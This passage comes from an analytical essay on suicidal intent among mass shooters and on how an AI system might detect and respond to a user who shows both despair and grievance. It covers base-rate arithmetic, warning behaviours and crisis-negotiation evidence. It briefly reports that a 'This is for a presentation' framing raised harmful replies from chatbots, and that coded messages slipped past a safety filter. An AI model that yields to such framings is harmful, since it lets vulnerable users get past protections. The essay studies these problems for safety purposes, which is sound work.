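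Peterson and Densley conclude from their data that mass public shootings "often resemble suicide crises with outward-directed violence layered on top", and that measures which reduce suicide can therefore reduce shootings too. In Knoll's account, the violence comes first and the suicide grows out of it. The percentages fit both accounts. They show that a wish or willingness to die is common among these men, and the first premise depends partly on this. But we can't tell from a man's death in an attack whether he first wanted to die or to kill.

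These men may differ from other suicidal people in whom they blame. *A Systematic Review Comparing the Pre-event Behaviours of Suicide by Mass Violence* (2025) describes people who blame themselves for their failures as more likely to die by suicide alone, and contrasts them with people who blame causes outside themselves. This fits the seven killers' lack of guilt. It also suggests that a reply written for an ordinary suicidal user, who may need to hear that he isn't to blame, could be wrong for the worker.

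### Three attitudes to one's own death

The Violence Project's category of shooters who "intended to die" covers at least three attitudes. Death may be the shooter's goal, a consequence he accepts, or part of a display. An appeal to his wish to live would work differently in each case.

The clearest example of death as a goal is the man who killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in 1996. About a year earlier, he had decided he'd had enough of being friendless and begun to think about suicide. By his own account, he first imagined a massacre ending with police killing him only weeks before the attack. For most of that year, someone who eased his wish to die might have prevented the attack without ever knowing it. He was also full of resentment, so this is far from certain. But a man like him is probably as ambivalent about death as other suicidal people, and appealing to the part of him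 that wants to live addresses his motive directly.

The Binghamton gunman also wanted to end what he called his "poor life". On Knoll's reading, he felt that suicide alone would leave his persecutors unpunished, so he killed other people in revenge. A reply to him would have had to address both his wish to die and his sense of injustice, without agreeing that strangers should suffer for that injustice.

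Other attackers accept that they will probably die but don't seek death. The Norwegian wrote beforehand that he had a better than 80% chance of dying, which reads more like a calculation than a wish, and he survived. If asked whether he wants to live, such a man may truthfully say yes and still attack. An appeal has to make his future worth more to him than it seems now. Knoll's point about obstacles applies here. A man who has lost his job and his friends gives up very little by dying, so practical help with money or work might do as much as a conversation about suicide. Even that may fail if he has a full life and is willing to die for a cause.

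Men who see their own death as part of a display are the hardest to answer. The Virginia Tech gunman compared his coming death to Christ's and said it would inspire the weak. Knoll writes that some of these men are willing to die so that they never "lose" the heroic self they have invented. Such a man can hear a plea to stay alive as a request to admit defeat, and he may take an alarmed reply as a sign that the performance is working.

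Mullen proposes taking the glory out of these attacks. He traces them back to *amok* in the Malay Peninsula, where humiliated young men would attack people at random until someone killed them. The Spectator Australia's *Few people are as dangerous as an insecure man mocked* (2025), a review of his recent book, describes how British colonial authorities in the nineteenth century gave police tools for capturing the attackers alive. Courts then sent them to psychiatric hospitals instead of hanging them. Mullen says that "shameful incarceration" replaced "honourable death", and that running amok virtually disappeared. Colonial rule also changed much else in those years, so the policy may not fully explain the decline. Still, the idea is plausible, and it suggests that the prospect of surviving as a patient or a prisoner might deter a man of this kind.

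The number of attackers who care about display is uncertain. The Violence Project finds that 26% left a manifesto, video or similar material, and that 10% filmed the attack, wore costumes or staged it in some way. But a man who leaves a message may want people to understand him without wanting to be famous.

These attitudes can also occur together. During a 1987 attack on a Melbourne office building, the gunman asked what the point of life was when nobody loves you, and demanded to know who was laughing now. He seems to have meant both remarks, the first as despair and the second as display. The worker's remark about next week is compatible with any of the three attitudes.

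### Leakage: a cry for help or a bid for fame

Many attackers tell someone about their plans before they act. Researchers call this leakage and disagree about why it happens. If it is a cry for help, the attacker partly wants someone to stop him, and a supportive reply gives him the response he wants. But the same reply gives him attention if he is seeking fame or enjoys frightening people.

Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, tested the two readings on 170 shooters from The Violence Project. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had told a third party that they intended to do harm; 35 men had mentioned a shooting and 44 had threatened violence more generally. Most did so in person. Fifteen told a coworker or boss and 14 told a wife or girlfriend, but only three told a mental health professional. Of the 52 who attacked workplaces,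 25 had told someone of their intent.

The researchers then built two statistical models. The cry-for-help model used signs of mental distress, and the fame-seeking model used signs such as planning, theatrical elements and interest in earlier massacres. Both adjusted for age, race, region, year and type of location. The results are odds ratios, in which 1 means no association and 7 means seven times the odds of leaking.

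| Factor | Odds ratio for leaking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier counseling | 7.0 | 2.0–24.8 |
| Suicidal before the attack | 3.7 | 1.0–13.6 |
| Intended to die in the attack | 1.5 | 0.5–4.9 |
| Depressed mood | 1.2 | 0.4–3.1 |
| Psychosis played a role | 0.3 | 0.1–0.8 |
| Fame-seeking motive | 0.3 | 0.0–2.4 |

The paper originally gave the fame-seeking motive (last row) an odds ratio of 11.9, which would have been the largest effect in either model and would have reversed the conclusion. The journal's correction, *Errors in Table* (2022), changed it to 0.3, but some copies still have the wrong number.

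Peterson and colleagues conclude that leakage is best described as a cry for help. The link with counseling is striking even in the raw counts, where 36 of the 49 men with a history of counseling leaked, compared with a little over a third of the rest. But the link may have more mundane explanations. A man who has been in counseling leaves more records and has more people around him listening for trouble. A threat may also be the reason someone sent him to counseling in the first place. And because the researchers treated missing information as a "no", a poorly documented man would tend to be recorded as having neither counseling nor leakage, which alone would produce some association between the two.

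The row on intent to die is a bigger problem for the case for responding. Pseudocommandos expect to die, but the men who intended to die leaked at an ordinary rate (29 of 68). Men the researchers coded as having been suicidal before the attack leaked much more often (35 of 53). The cry-for-help reading is therefore best supported for men with a known suicidal history, and has little support for those whose wish to die appeared in the attack.

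The evidence against the fame interpretation is weak. The researchers coded only 12 men as having a fame-seeking motive, and eight of them leaked. With so few men, the interval around the estimate runs from almost no leakage to more than double the odds. Men who showed an interest in past massacres, or who gave the crime theatrical elements, also leaked more often than others, but not after the researchers adjusted for age, race and location. The paper describes fame-seekers as often young white men who attack schools, so those adjustments may remove part of the difference the researchers were looking for.

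The men who leaked their plans also killed more people, an average of 8.5 compared with 6.1 for those who didn't. One would not expect this of men who hoped someone would stop them. The records may be misleading here too, because reporters investigate the deadliest attacks more thoroughly and so find more leakage.

A single remark can also express both motives. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* (2025) lists hints of coming fame and talk of going out in a "blaze of glory" among the forms leakage can take, and both are also ways of saying that one expects to die. Some leakage is barely recognizable as a sign of either motive. One of the seven killers Cantor studied met a friend on his way to the Sydney shopping center where he killed seven people in 1991, and quoted a line from a novel about needing to go home because he might hurt someone. He may have been expressing last-minute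 reluctance or making a private joke, and no friend could reasonably have recognized the line as a warning.

The data support the cry-for-help reading somewhat better than its rival, but they mainly show that men with a troubled history leak their plans more. They don't show that these men wanted someone to stop them. The worker may not even think he is telling anyone, since he is asking a machine for help.

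In December 2005, on the day campus police warned him about harassing other students, the Virginia Tech gunman wrote to a roommate that he might as well kill himself. He spent a night in a psychiatric facility. At a counseling appointment the next day, he called the remark a joke, and no one scheduled another appointment. He carried out the attack 16 months later. He had received only an assessment and an invitation to come back, and the attack came too long afterward for anyone to know what more contact would have done, so his case doesn't show that a brief response is useless.

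Peterson and colleagues warn that suspending, firing or prosecuting a man who leaks may deepen both his grievance and his wish to die, and they recommend suicide prevention and crisis services instead. Their study can't test that advice because its dataset doesn't include men who told someone, got help and did not attack. *Sharing information to stop mass shootings (SISMS)* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) has a similar gap. It examined 175 perpetrators with identifiable warning behaviors or communications, all of whom went on to attack.

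## How far a conversation can reveal suicidal or violent intent

Studies of attackers start from an attack and look back at what the attacker had said. An assistant has to start from a message and infer what its writer intends, and almost no one who writes angrily about weapons will ever attack anyone. So the third premise, that an assistant can recognize the wish to die well enough to act on it, depends partly on how common that wish is among people who write such messages and on what the assistant would do about it.

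### Base rates and a worked example

The base rate of a condition is the share of a group that has it. A detector's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its flags that are correct. If the base rate is *b*, and a detector catches a share *s* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then

*PPV* = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a company looks only at users who ask about weapons while voicing a grievance. Every input below is an assumption, chosen for illustration.

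- 1 in 100,000 of these users will carry out an attack.
- 1 in 5 is suicidal.
- For either condition, the detector catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

A million such users would produce these results:

| | Future attackers | Suicidal users |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10 | 200,000 |
| Correct flags | 9 | 180,000 |
| False flags | about 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 1 in 1,100 | about 96% |

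The detector is equally good at identifying suicidal and violent intent, but almost all of its attack flags are wrong because so few users are attackers. For half of those flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about nine users in a million.

With different inputs, suicide flags would still be right far more often than attack flags. About 8% of attack flags would be right if attackers were a hundred times as common, and about 65% of suicide flags would be right if only 1 in 50 users were suicidal. The 1% rate of false flags is probably the least certain assumption, because everyone in this group sounds a little like the dismissed worker. If that rate were 10%, 69% of suicide flags and about 1 in 11,000 attack flags would be right.

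The comparison is unfair in one respect, because "suicidal" describes a person's current state, while "will attack" is a prediction. Predictions of suicide are also usually wrong. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies of whether people who voice suicidal thoughts later die by suicide. In the studies that followed people over time, for an average of nine years, 1.7% of those who had voiced such thoughts died by suicide. Outside psychiatric settings, the figure was 0.3%. About 60% of the people who died by suicide had not voiced suicidal thoughts when assessed.

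Machine learning has not made suicide and self-harm reliably predictable. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies and calculated how often an algorithm of roughly typical accuracy would be right when it flagged someone as at risk: 0.1% of the time in a low-risk population, 17% in a medium-risk one and 66% in a high-risk one. They advise hospitals to stop sorting patients by predicted risk, and to assess and respond to the needs of everyone they treat for self-harm.

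That advice suits an assistant too. It can reply kindly to the worker's despair without predicting whether he will die, because he has already told it how he feels. Concluding that an attack is coming would require predicting a very rare event, and his words may be poor evidence for that.

But the worker has gone further than a typical flagged user by naming the people he blames and saying when he expects to be dead. If such details are 100 times as common among future attackers as among the other people the detector flags, his chance of attacking rises from about 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 12. That is alarmingly high, but he would still probably not attack.

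### What detectors find in real conversations

The best-known estimate of how many users are in danger comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which puts the share of users active in a given week whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent at about 0.15%. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that as 1.2 million people, out of more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The OpenAI post also covers psychosis, mania and emotional reliance on AI, but gives no estimate of how many users might hurt others.

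OpenAI warns that when conversations are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate considerably. For instance, if 0.15% of all users were suicidal and a company ran the detector from the worked example on everyone, only about 12% of its flags would be right. The estimate also leaves out people who show no explicit sign.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that detects suicidal thoughts and self-injury. They used real conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six authors. Clinicians who couldn't see the detector's results read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The detector had flagged all six and five others, so about 55% of its flags were right. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of the remaining conversations,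 close to the 1% in the worked example. With only six true cases in the sample, the share of such cases it catches could be as low as 54%.

The company had set this detector to flag too much because clinicians would check what it flagged. This is sensible when a mistaken flag only takes some of a reviewer's time.

People sometimes express despair indirectly. One user of the chatbot Ash invented a code of shapes and colors for thoughts of self-harm and their urgency. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate safety filter didn't flag the messages. In a wider sample of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed that the filter had missed 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. A model that follows the conversation may therefore respond well even when a filter misses the danger.

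These results support the third premise for people who express their despair, even indirectly. They offer little help with people who hide it, and most of the mass shooters in the last section left no record of having told anyone about their despair.

### How sure an assistant needs to be

Doctors often have to treat patients before the diagnosis is certain. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer worked out how certain a doctor needs to be, and *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* points out that the same reasoning applies to other decisions, such as whether to refer a patient to a higher level of care.

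Let *p* be the probability that the risk is real, *B* the benefit of acting on a true case and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. On average, acting brings a benefit of *pB* and a cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of *B* to *C*. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm, which is worth giving when the probability of disease is above 10%. Among the 41 people tested, nearly all practicing physicians, fewer chose to treat as the ratio fell. But a model that included intuition and anticipated regret fitted their choices better than the formula alone. These probably influence a company reviewer who is thinking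 about news coverage at least as much.

The table applies the formula to three responses. The ratios are again assumptions, and the last column comes from the worked example.

| Response | Risk in question | Assumed *B* to *C* | Act if *p* is above | *p* after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caring sentence | User is suicidal | 50 to 1 | 2% | 96% |
| Refusing help that could serve an attack | User will attack | 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 0.09% |
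| A police report | User will attack | 100 to 1 | 1% | 0.09% |

About 2.5% of the users the detector doesn't flag would be suicidal, which is still above the 2% threshold for including a caring sentence. The detector therefore hardly matters for this decision, and an assistant could reasonably ask almost anyone in this group how they are doing. But a stock phrase grates if it appears every time someone mentions a rifle, and people eventually stop reading it.

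Refusal also meets its threshold, even though about 1,100 of every 1,101 people refused would never have attacked anyone. The assistant can therefore decline the worker's request without believing he is a killer. But if he can easily find the same help elsewhere, *B* is smaller and the threshold is higher.

On these numbers, reporting a typical flagged user to the police is not justified. The company would report about 10,000 harmless people for every nine attackers, and officers would have little time for each report. Many of those harmless people would be suicidal. The researcher who led the 2009 study of suicide by cop thinks the arrival of the police often triggers the decision to die, so a mistaken report could cause a death.

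Someone might reply that an attack can kill ten people, while most mistaken police visits end with an apology. If a report on a real attacker does more than about 1,100 times as much good as a mistaken report does harm, the formula favors reporting every flag. That ratio isn't absurd, but the formula can't be used to determine whether it is right. I would not expect police to stop most of the nine, and *B* has to account for those failures. A ratio of 100 to 1 is enough to favor reporting the worker, whose chance of attacking might be 1 in 12. Criteria for calling the police should therefore include details like his, which a flag alone doesn't capture.

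### Which warning behaviors appear in text

Threat assessors, who include psychologists and police officers, judge whether someone is moving toward an attack. Many look for eight warning behaviors that J. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist who co-wrote the 2009 study, proposed with three colleagues in *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* (2012). The definitions below follow Deisinger's *Summary of Proximal & Distal Warning Behaviors* (2021). The last column is a judgment about what an assistant could see.

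| Behavior | Meaning | Visible in a conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Requests for help are; purchases and visits aren't |
| Fixation | Growing, angry preoccupation with a person or cause | Yes, over many messages |
| Identification | Wanting to be a pseudocommando or warrior, or identifying with earlier attackers | Yes |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, perhaps to test whether he can do it | Only if he mentions it |
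| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity related to the target | Partly |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of the intent to do harm | Yes, if he tells the assistant |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police | Only if he drafts it there |
| Last resort | Desperation that seems to leave no choice but violence | Yes |

Last-resort language is the hardest to separate from ordinary despair. Deisinger describes a person who feels driven to act, sees no alternative to violence and thinks the consequences are justified. Losing a partner or a job often triggers this state. *The concept of last resort in threat assessment* (2025), a research review, concludes that last resort correlates with targeted attacks and discusses its relationship to depression.

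A man who says "there's nothing left for me" is in despair, but if he says "they've left me no choice," he may see violence as his last resort. The worker has lost his job and expects to die, but he hasn't said that violence is his only option. An assistant could learn more by asking him what he thinks his options are.

Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, tested how well the eight behaviors predict violence. They used an online job site to survey 257 people who said they had threatened someone. Of these, 133 went on to commit or attempt violence. The violent group reported an average of 5.3 warning behaviors and the nonviolent group 2.1. Last-resort behavior was present in 81 of the 133 violent people (61%) and 23 of the 124 others (19%).

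Last-resort behavior was about three times as common among violent people as among nonviolent people. If that ratio held for the users in the worked example, seeing the behavior in a user would raise the estimated chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 30,000. Planning, energy bursts and novel aggression were the strongest predictors, and last-resort behavior did not improve the model's predictions once those three were included.

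One of their less prominent results was that last-resort behavior and planning tended to occur together among people who became violent (a correlation of 0.48) but were barely related among the others (0.15). This was the only pair of behaviors for which the groups clearly differed. Despair combined with planning may therefore be a worse sign than either alone, and the worker's message contains both.

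This study supports only cautious conclusions, because the participants were describing their own past and it counted shoving and spitting as violence. Only 24 of the 133 reported an attempted or actual homicide. In *The Warning Behaviors of Anders Breivik*, a paper about a single mass killer, Meloy, Habermeyer and Guldimann (2015) acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that these patterns predict targeted violence, and that they may be very hard to distinguish from the "noise" of other cases.

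Cohen, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Linguistic Markers for Radical Violence in Social Media*, proposed using software to look for "weak signals" of radical violence in extremist web forums. *The Grievance Dictionary* (van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues, 2020) reports that studies of this kind usually test whether software can tell texts by violent people from texts by a nonviolent comparison group. Such a test can make a detector look far better than it would be in use, because attackers make up a large share of the sample but almost none of the public.

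Human threat assessors also have information that an assistant lacks, because they can speak to a man's family and coworkers and find out whether he owns a gun. Mother Jones, which interviewed five threat assessors for an April 2026 article, notes that a chat gives at most a partial picture of someone's behavior and circumstances. One assessor had seen about half a dozen recent threat cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible violence at work.

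### Risk that builds over several conversations

The worker reveals everything in one message, but other users do so over several conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response.

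| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across separate conversations | 39% | 52% |

The second row is for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The missing rates also make it hard to conclude much from the differences between the four figures.

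The results also cover only people who are in danger or dangerous. They don't show how often the model treats a harmless user as a threat, and that rate largely determines how often its suspicions are right. OpenAI checked ordinary chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about quality, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a small number of badly misjudged people. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could carry over into the user's next conversation, where he has no obvious way to correct it.

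OpenAI scores suicide and harm to others separately, and so do most researchers. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) sorts messages into six kinds of crisis, including suicidal ideation and violent thoughts, but gives each message a single label. The worker's message would have to be labeled as one or the other. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses a test set with the same categories, with 380 single messages about suicidal thoughts and 21 about violent ones. None of its 112 longer conversations is about violent thoughts.

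*DistressBench* (2026) is a more demanding test, with 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counselors, but it covers only suicide and self-harm. Its results suggest that recognition is only part of the problem, since even the strongest model failed to direct the user to help in 15.9% of the conversations where it had recognized the danger. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) covers both suicide and violence against others but puts them in one category, so a correct answer wouldn't show whether the model had identified who was in danger.

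None of these tests scores a reply to someone who is both suicidal and planning to hurt others. Real users do combine the two. According to a television station's analysis cited by Mother Jones, the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University had expressed suicidal thoughts in earlier conversations with ChatGPT and asked what happens to school shooters in court. A useful test would include both messages like the worker's and similar messages from people who mean no harm.

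### Three people a detector could mistake for the worker

A hunter with depression might ask about a rifle, complain about the manager who fired him and say he can't see the point of going on. It would be correct to flag him as a suicide risk but not as a potential attacker. An assistant should respond to his despair before his question about the rifle, because the rifle probably endangers him more than anyone else. Reporting him to the police would be especially dangerous, because it would send officers to an armed, despairing man who had threatened nobody, which is how some suicides by cop begin.

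A novelist might paste in a character's message that matches the worker's almost word for word, and both flags would be wrong. She can say that it is fiction, but this is weak evidence because the worker could say the same. Models have sometimes given such claims too much weight. When Stamatis and colleagues added "This is for a presentation" to prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of harmful replies rose from 44% to 54% for GPT-5.1 and from 0.4% to 10% for Ash, though it fell for GPT-5.2.

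The assistant doesn't have to decide whether the writer is telling the truth. It can help with the character's shame, his voice and what his sister notices, and leave out any detail the writer could use in real life if he is in fact the worker.

The third person is a woman whose former partner has threatened to kill her. She names him, writes that she won't be alive next week and asks about a weapon. The worker used almost the same words about next week, but this woman is describing a fear. A detector might flag her as suicidal, as a future attacker or as both. Some tests cover people in her position. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes suicidal ideation and domestic violence among its seven types of crisis. Her message could fit both types, since a frightened person may also want to die.

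Wrongly refusing her does far more harm than wrongly refusing the novelist. If *C* were a hundred times higher, the threshold for refusal would rise from 0.01% to about 1%, and an attack flag would no longer justify turning her away. The harm also depends on what the assistant refuses. Instructions for attacking a building would not protect her, so withholding them does her no harm. Advice about protective orders, shelters and planning a safe way out could save her life, and the assistant should give it even if it can't rule out that she is lying.

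Asking her whether she is thinking of killing herself or is afraid that someone will kill her would distinguish her from the worker better than any flag.

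## What helps a person who wants to be killed: evidence from crisis work

An assistant that recognizes the worker wants to die can help only if its reply affects that wish. The case for responding depends on the assumption that brief contact can do this. Police officers make the same assumption when someone asks them to shoot, and they often have only minutes to decide what to say. Clinicians and crisis counselors rely on it every day and have measured their results more carefully than police have, though mostly with people who threaten nobody else.

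### The police protocol

In 2019 the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a research organization whose members are police chiefs and sheriffs, published *Suicide by Cop*, a three-step protocol for ordinary patrol officers. PERF knew of no earlier training protocol on the subject. PERF staff wrote it with police trainers, tactical officers and John Nicoletti, a police psychologist.

1. Officers first make themselves and bystanders safe. Besides protecting people, this changes who is in charge. In Nicoletti's view, a person shouting "kill me" controls the encounter until the officer is out of danger.
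2. Officers avoid aiming a gun at a suicidal person who doesn't have one. Aiming makes him more anxious and contradicts any offer of help. It may even give him the idea of dying this way. If he does have a gun, officers have few options and treat the call like any other involving an armed person.
3. Officers talk to him slowly, for as long as it takes. A suicidal person feels that everything is urgent, and an unhurried voice works against that feeling. Time also allows a supervisor or a specialist team to arrive.

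Only the third step carries over to a text conversation. For that step, PERF advises officers not to lecture, set deadlines, lie or tell the person that things aren't so bad. They should ask "what" questions and avoid "why" questions, because PERF thinks that asking a man why he wants to die makes him dwell on it. A key question is whether there is something in his life that he really enjoys. If he says no, the officer asks about the past, and then about what he would like to do someday.

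Officers also make one small request at a time, such as asking him to sit on a bench, and thank him when he does. Grubb (2023) explains in *Effective Police Negotiation* that someone who has agreed to a small request starts to see himself as cooperative, and he then finds a larger request harder to refuse.

Nobody has published results for the protocol itself. PERF supports it with records from the Los Angeles mental health unit, whose officers used no force in 81% of incidents. But those incidents happened before the protocol existed, and only 4% of the people involved had a gun. Police Chief Magazine attributes much of this result to the department's training, but the study didn't compare these people with similar people who met untrained officers.

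Still, one encouraging result comes from Los Angeles, where officers used less force on people who said they wanted to die or asked to be shot, and more on people who were armed, aggressive or resisting. Perhaps hearing the wish gave officers something to talk about, or perhaps people who talk about dying are less likely to be attacking someone at the time.

The protocol is part of a larger course, Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT), which researchers have tested. More than 800 agencies have received the training, according to a presentation to the Vermont Legislature (2026). The course covers encounters with people who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun, and one of its seven modules is about suicide by cop.

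*Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,563 officers in Indianapolis. Police districts received the course in random order, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison. In the first year after training, the number of people on whom officers used force fell by 19.6%, and the number injured fell by 25.2%. Injuries to officers didn't change. But arrests also fell by 15.3%, which gave officers fewer occasions to use force. After allowing for this, Engel and colleagues put the smallest plausible effect of the training at 5% for force and 11.5% for injuries.

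These figures cover all uses of force, and most of the people involved were probably not trying to die. *Reassessing Police De-Escalation Training*, a Niskanen Center review (2026), found eight rigorous field studies of six courses, and only ICAT and a Chicago course showed reductions in force. A Cincinnati course based on ICAT had no measurable effect. Engel led two of the three ICAT evaluations and helped write the review, so a replication by researchers unconnected to her would be useful.

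### What crisis negotiators do

Negotiators usually have more time than patrol officers, and many of the people they meet are suicidal. Grubb found suicide threats in 51% of the cases she studied. In Scotland, the person threatened their own life in 59% of the incidents that negotiators attended between 2005 and 2008.

In most models of negotiation, the negotiator calms the person, builds a relationship with him, and only then tries to change what he does. Intense anger or despair makes it harder to weigh alternatives, so an argument that would persuade a calm man may not persuade him. In one model, which borrows from programs that help people stop smoking, a negotiator wouldn't ask a man to surrender in the first minute, because the man hasn't yet considered doing anything different. A reply that only tells the worker to call a helpline skips the same stages.

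Negotiators build the relationship through active listening, which includes naming the person's emotion, paraphrasing what he says, asking open questions and using silence. PERF, however, tells officers never to go silent, because the person's mind may return to negative thoughts. Both approaches sound sensible, but neither Grubb nor PERF cites a test comparing them.

Grubb acknowledges that nobody has validated a model of effective negotiation, and much of her evidence comes from psychotherapy. In one analysis of 24 studies, the quality of the relationship between therapist and client correlated at 0.26 with the outcome, which accounts for about 7% of the variation between clients. Some of that correlation may arise because clients who are getting better like their therapists more. The findings also may not apply to crisis negotiation, because therapy usually lasts for weeks and the client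 has chosen to come.

Police guidance offers little on how to respond to a grievance. The main exception is police psychologist Laurence Miller's *Suicide by Cop* (2006), which recommends reassurance, agreeing to reasonable requests and "realistic optimism". In one example, a man wants his back pay. The negotiator admits he can't make the employer pay, but tells the man other people have found lawyers, filed claims and eventually got a fair deal. This response takes the grievance seriously without endorsing revenge, and it would suit the worker better than a question about his hobbies.

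Miller's advice comes from experience rather than experiments. Eight years later, Sarno and Van Hasselt reviewed the literature in *Suicide by cop: implications for crisis (hostage) negotiations* (2014). They reported that these incidents are more likely to end well if officers offer reassurance, comply with reasonable requests and suggest realistic options, which is nearly the same advice as Miller's. But they also describe a "dearth of empirical knowledge", so their review may show only that experts agree with one another. Flynn and Homant, quoted in *Suicide by Cop and Civil Liability for Police*, were more skeptical and saw little evidence that any particular tactic works across situations.

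In the same forensic review, longer standoffs tended to end better. That alone doesn't show that talking saves lives, because an early shooting makes a standoff short, and some of the people who survive long standoffs may never have been close to attacking.

Larger datasets have a similar problem. Pace, Benning and colleagues analyzed an FBI database of hostage and barricade incidents from 1982 to 2023. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, incidents were more likely to end through negotiation if a trained responder made the first contact. Success was also more likely with contact through a "technological voice", which presumably means a telephone or similar device, and less likely with a bullhorn. But police may use a bullhorn when someone won't pick up the phone, so the device itself may not explain the difference. The result still suggests that negotiators can succeed without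 meeting the person face to face.

### Asking directly about suicide

PERF warns officers against asking why a person wants to die. Clinicians have much more closely studied the effect of asking whether he wants to die, because many people fear the question will plant the idea.

Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 papers on adults and adolescents. None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about them. A later meta-analysis by Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, found small reductions in suicidal thoughts after participants were asked such questions.

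The clearest experiment took place in six high schools in New York State, where Madelyn Gould and colleagues surveyed 2,342 students for *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005). A random half were asked about suicide. Two days later, those students were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Among students who had previously attempted suicide, those who had been asked about it appeared less suicidal than those who had not.

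This matters for the worker because the students answered a written survey, with no counselor's voice to soften the question. However, the evidence mainly shows that asking does no harm. How much good it does depends on what comes after the answer. The researchers also didn't recruit people who were planning an attack, who might take the question as a sign that someone is about to call the police.

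### Safety plans and distance from a weapon

A safety plan is a short written list that a suicidal person makes with a clinician. It lists, in order, the signs that a crisis is coming, things he can do on his own to get through it, people and places that could distract him, people he could ask for help, and professionals he could call. The last part covers how to keep dangerous items out of reach.

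Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) tested safety plans in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department*. At five veterans' hospitals, 1,186 patients made a plan and then received follow-up calls, while 454 patients at four other hospitals received the usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of the first group and 5.3% of the second showed suicidal behavior. If the plans and calls caused the whole difference, they prevented suicidal behavior in about one patient in 44. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. Because the first group received both the plan and the calls, the study also can't show how much each contributed.

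Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) pooled six studies in *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*. People who made safety plans had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behavior, but no clear reduction in suicidal thoughts. These results suggest that contact can sometimes prevent suicidal behavior even while the wish to die remains. That might be enough to protect the worker's colleagues, as long as whatever holds him back from suicide also holds him back from the attack.

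The final item on the plan has strong independent support. In 2006 the Israeli army stopped letting many soldiers take their rifles home on weekends. Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues (2010) report in *Decrease in Suicide Rates After a Change of Policy Reducing Access to Firearms in Adolescents* that suicides among soldiers fell by about 40%. Most of the drop came from fewer gun suicides on weekends, and weekday suicides didn't change significantly. The soldiers had their rifles back within days, so even a short, predictable gap in access seems to have saved lives.

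The worker is asking for help with a weapon, so he may not have one yet, and refusing him is a way to keep him away from one. The Israeli result gives some reason to think a refusal could help even if he might eventually get what he wants elsewhere. But the army physically kept the rifles, whereas an assistant withholds only its own help.

The only evidence in this section about people who had threatened mass violence also concerns keeping them away from weapons. California courts can order someone who appears dangerous to give up their guns temporarily. *Extreme Risk Protection Orders Intended to Prevent Mass Shootings* (Wintemute, Pear and colleagues, 2019) describes 21 cases in which courts did this after someone threatened a mass shooting. None of the threatened shootings had happened by the time the paper was written, and the researchers found no suicides among the people under the orders.

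That is good news, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of the 21 had the worker's chance of attacking (roughly 1 in 12, as estimated in the last section), there would be about a 16% chance of seeing no attacks even if the orders did nothing. The orders also depend on courts and police, so this result is little evidence about the effects of conversation.

### Crisis lines and follow-up contact

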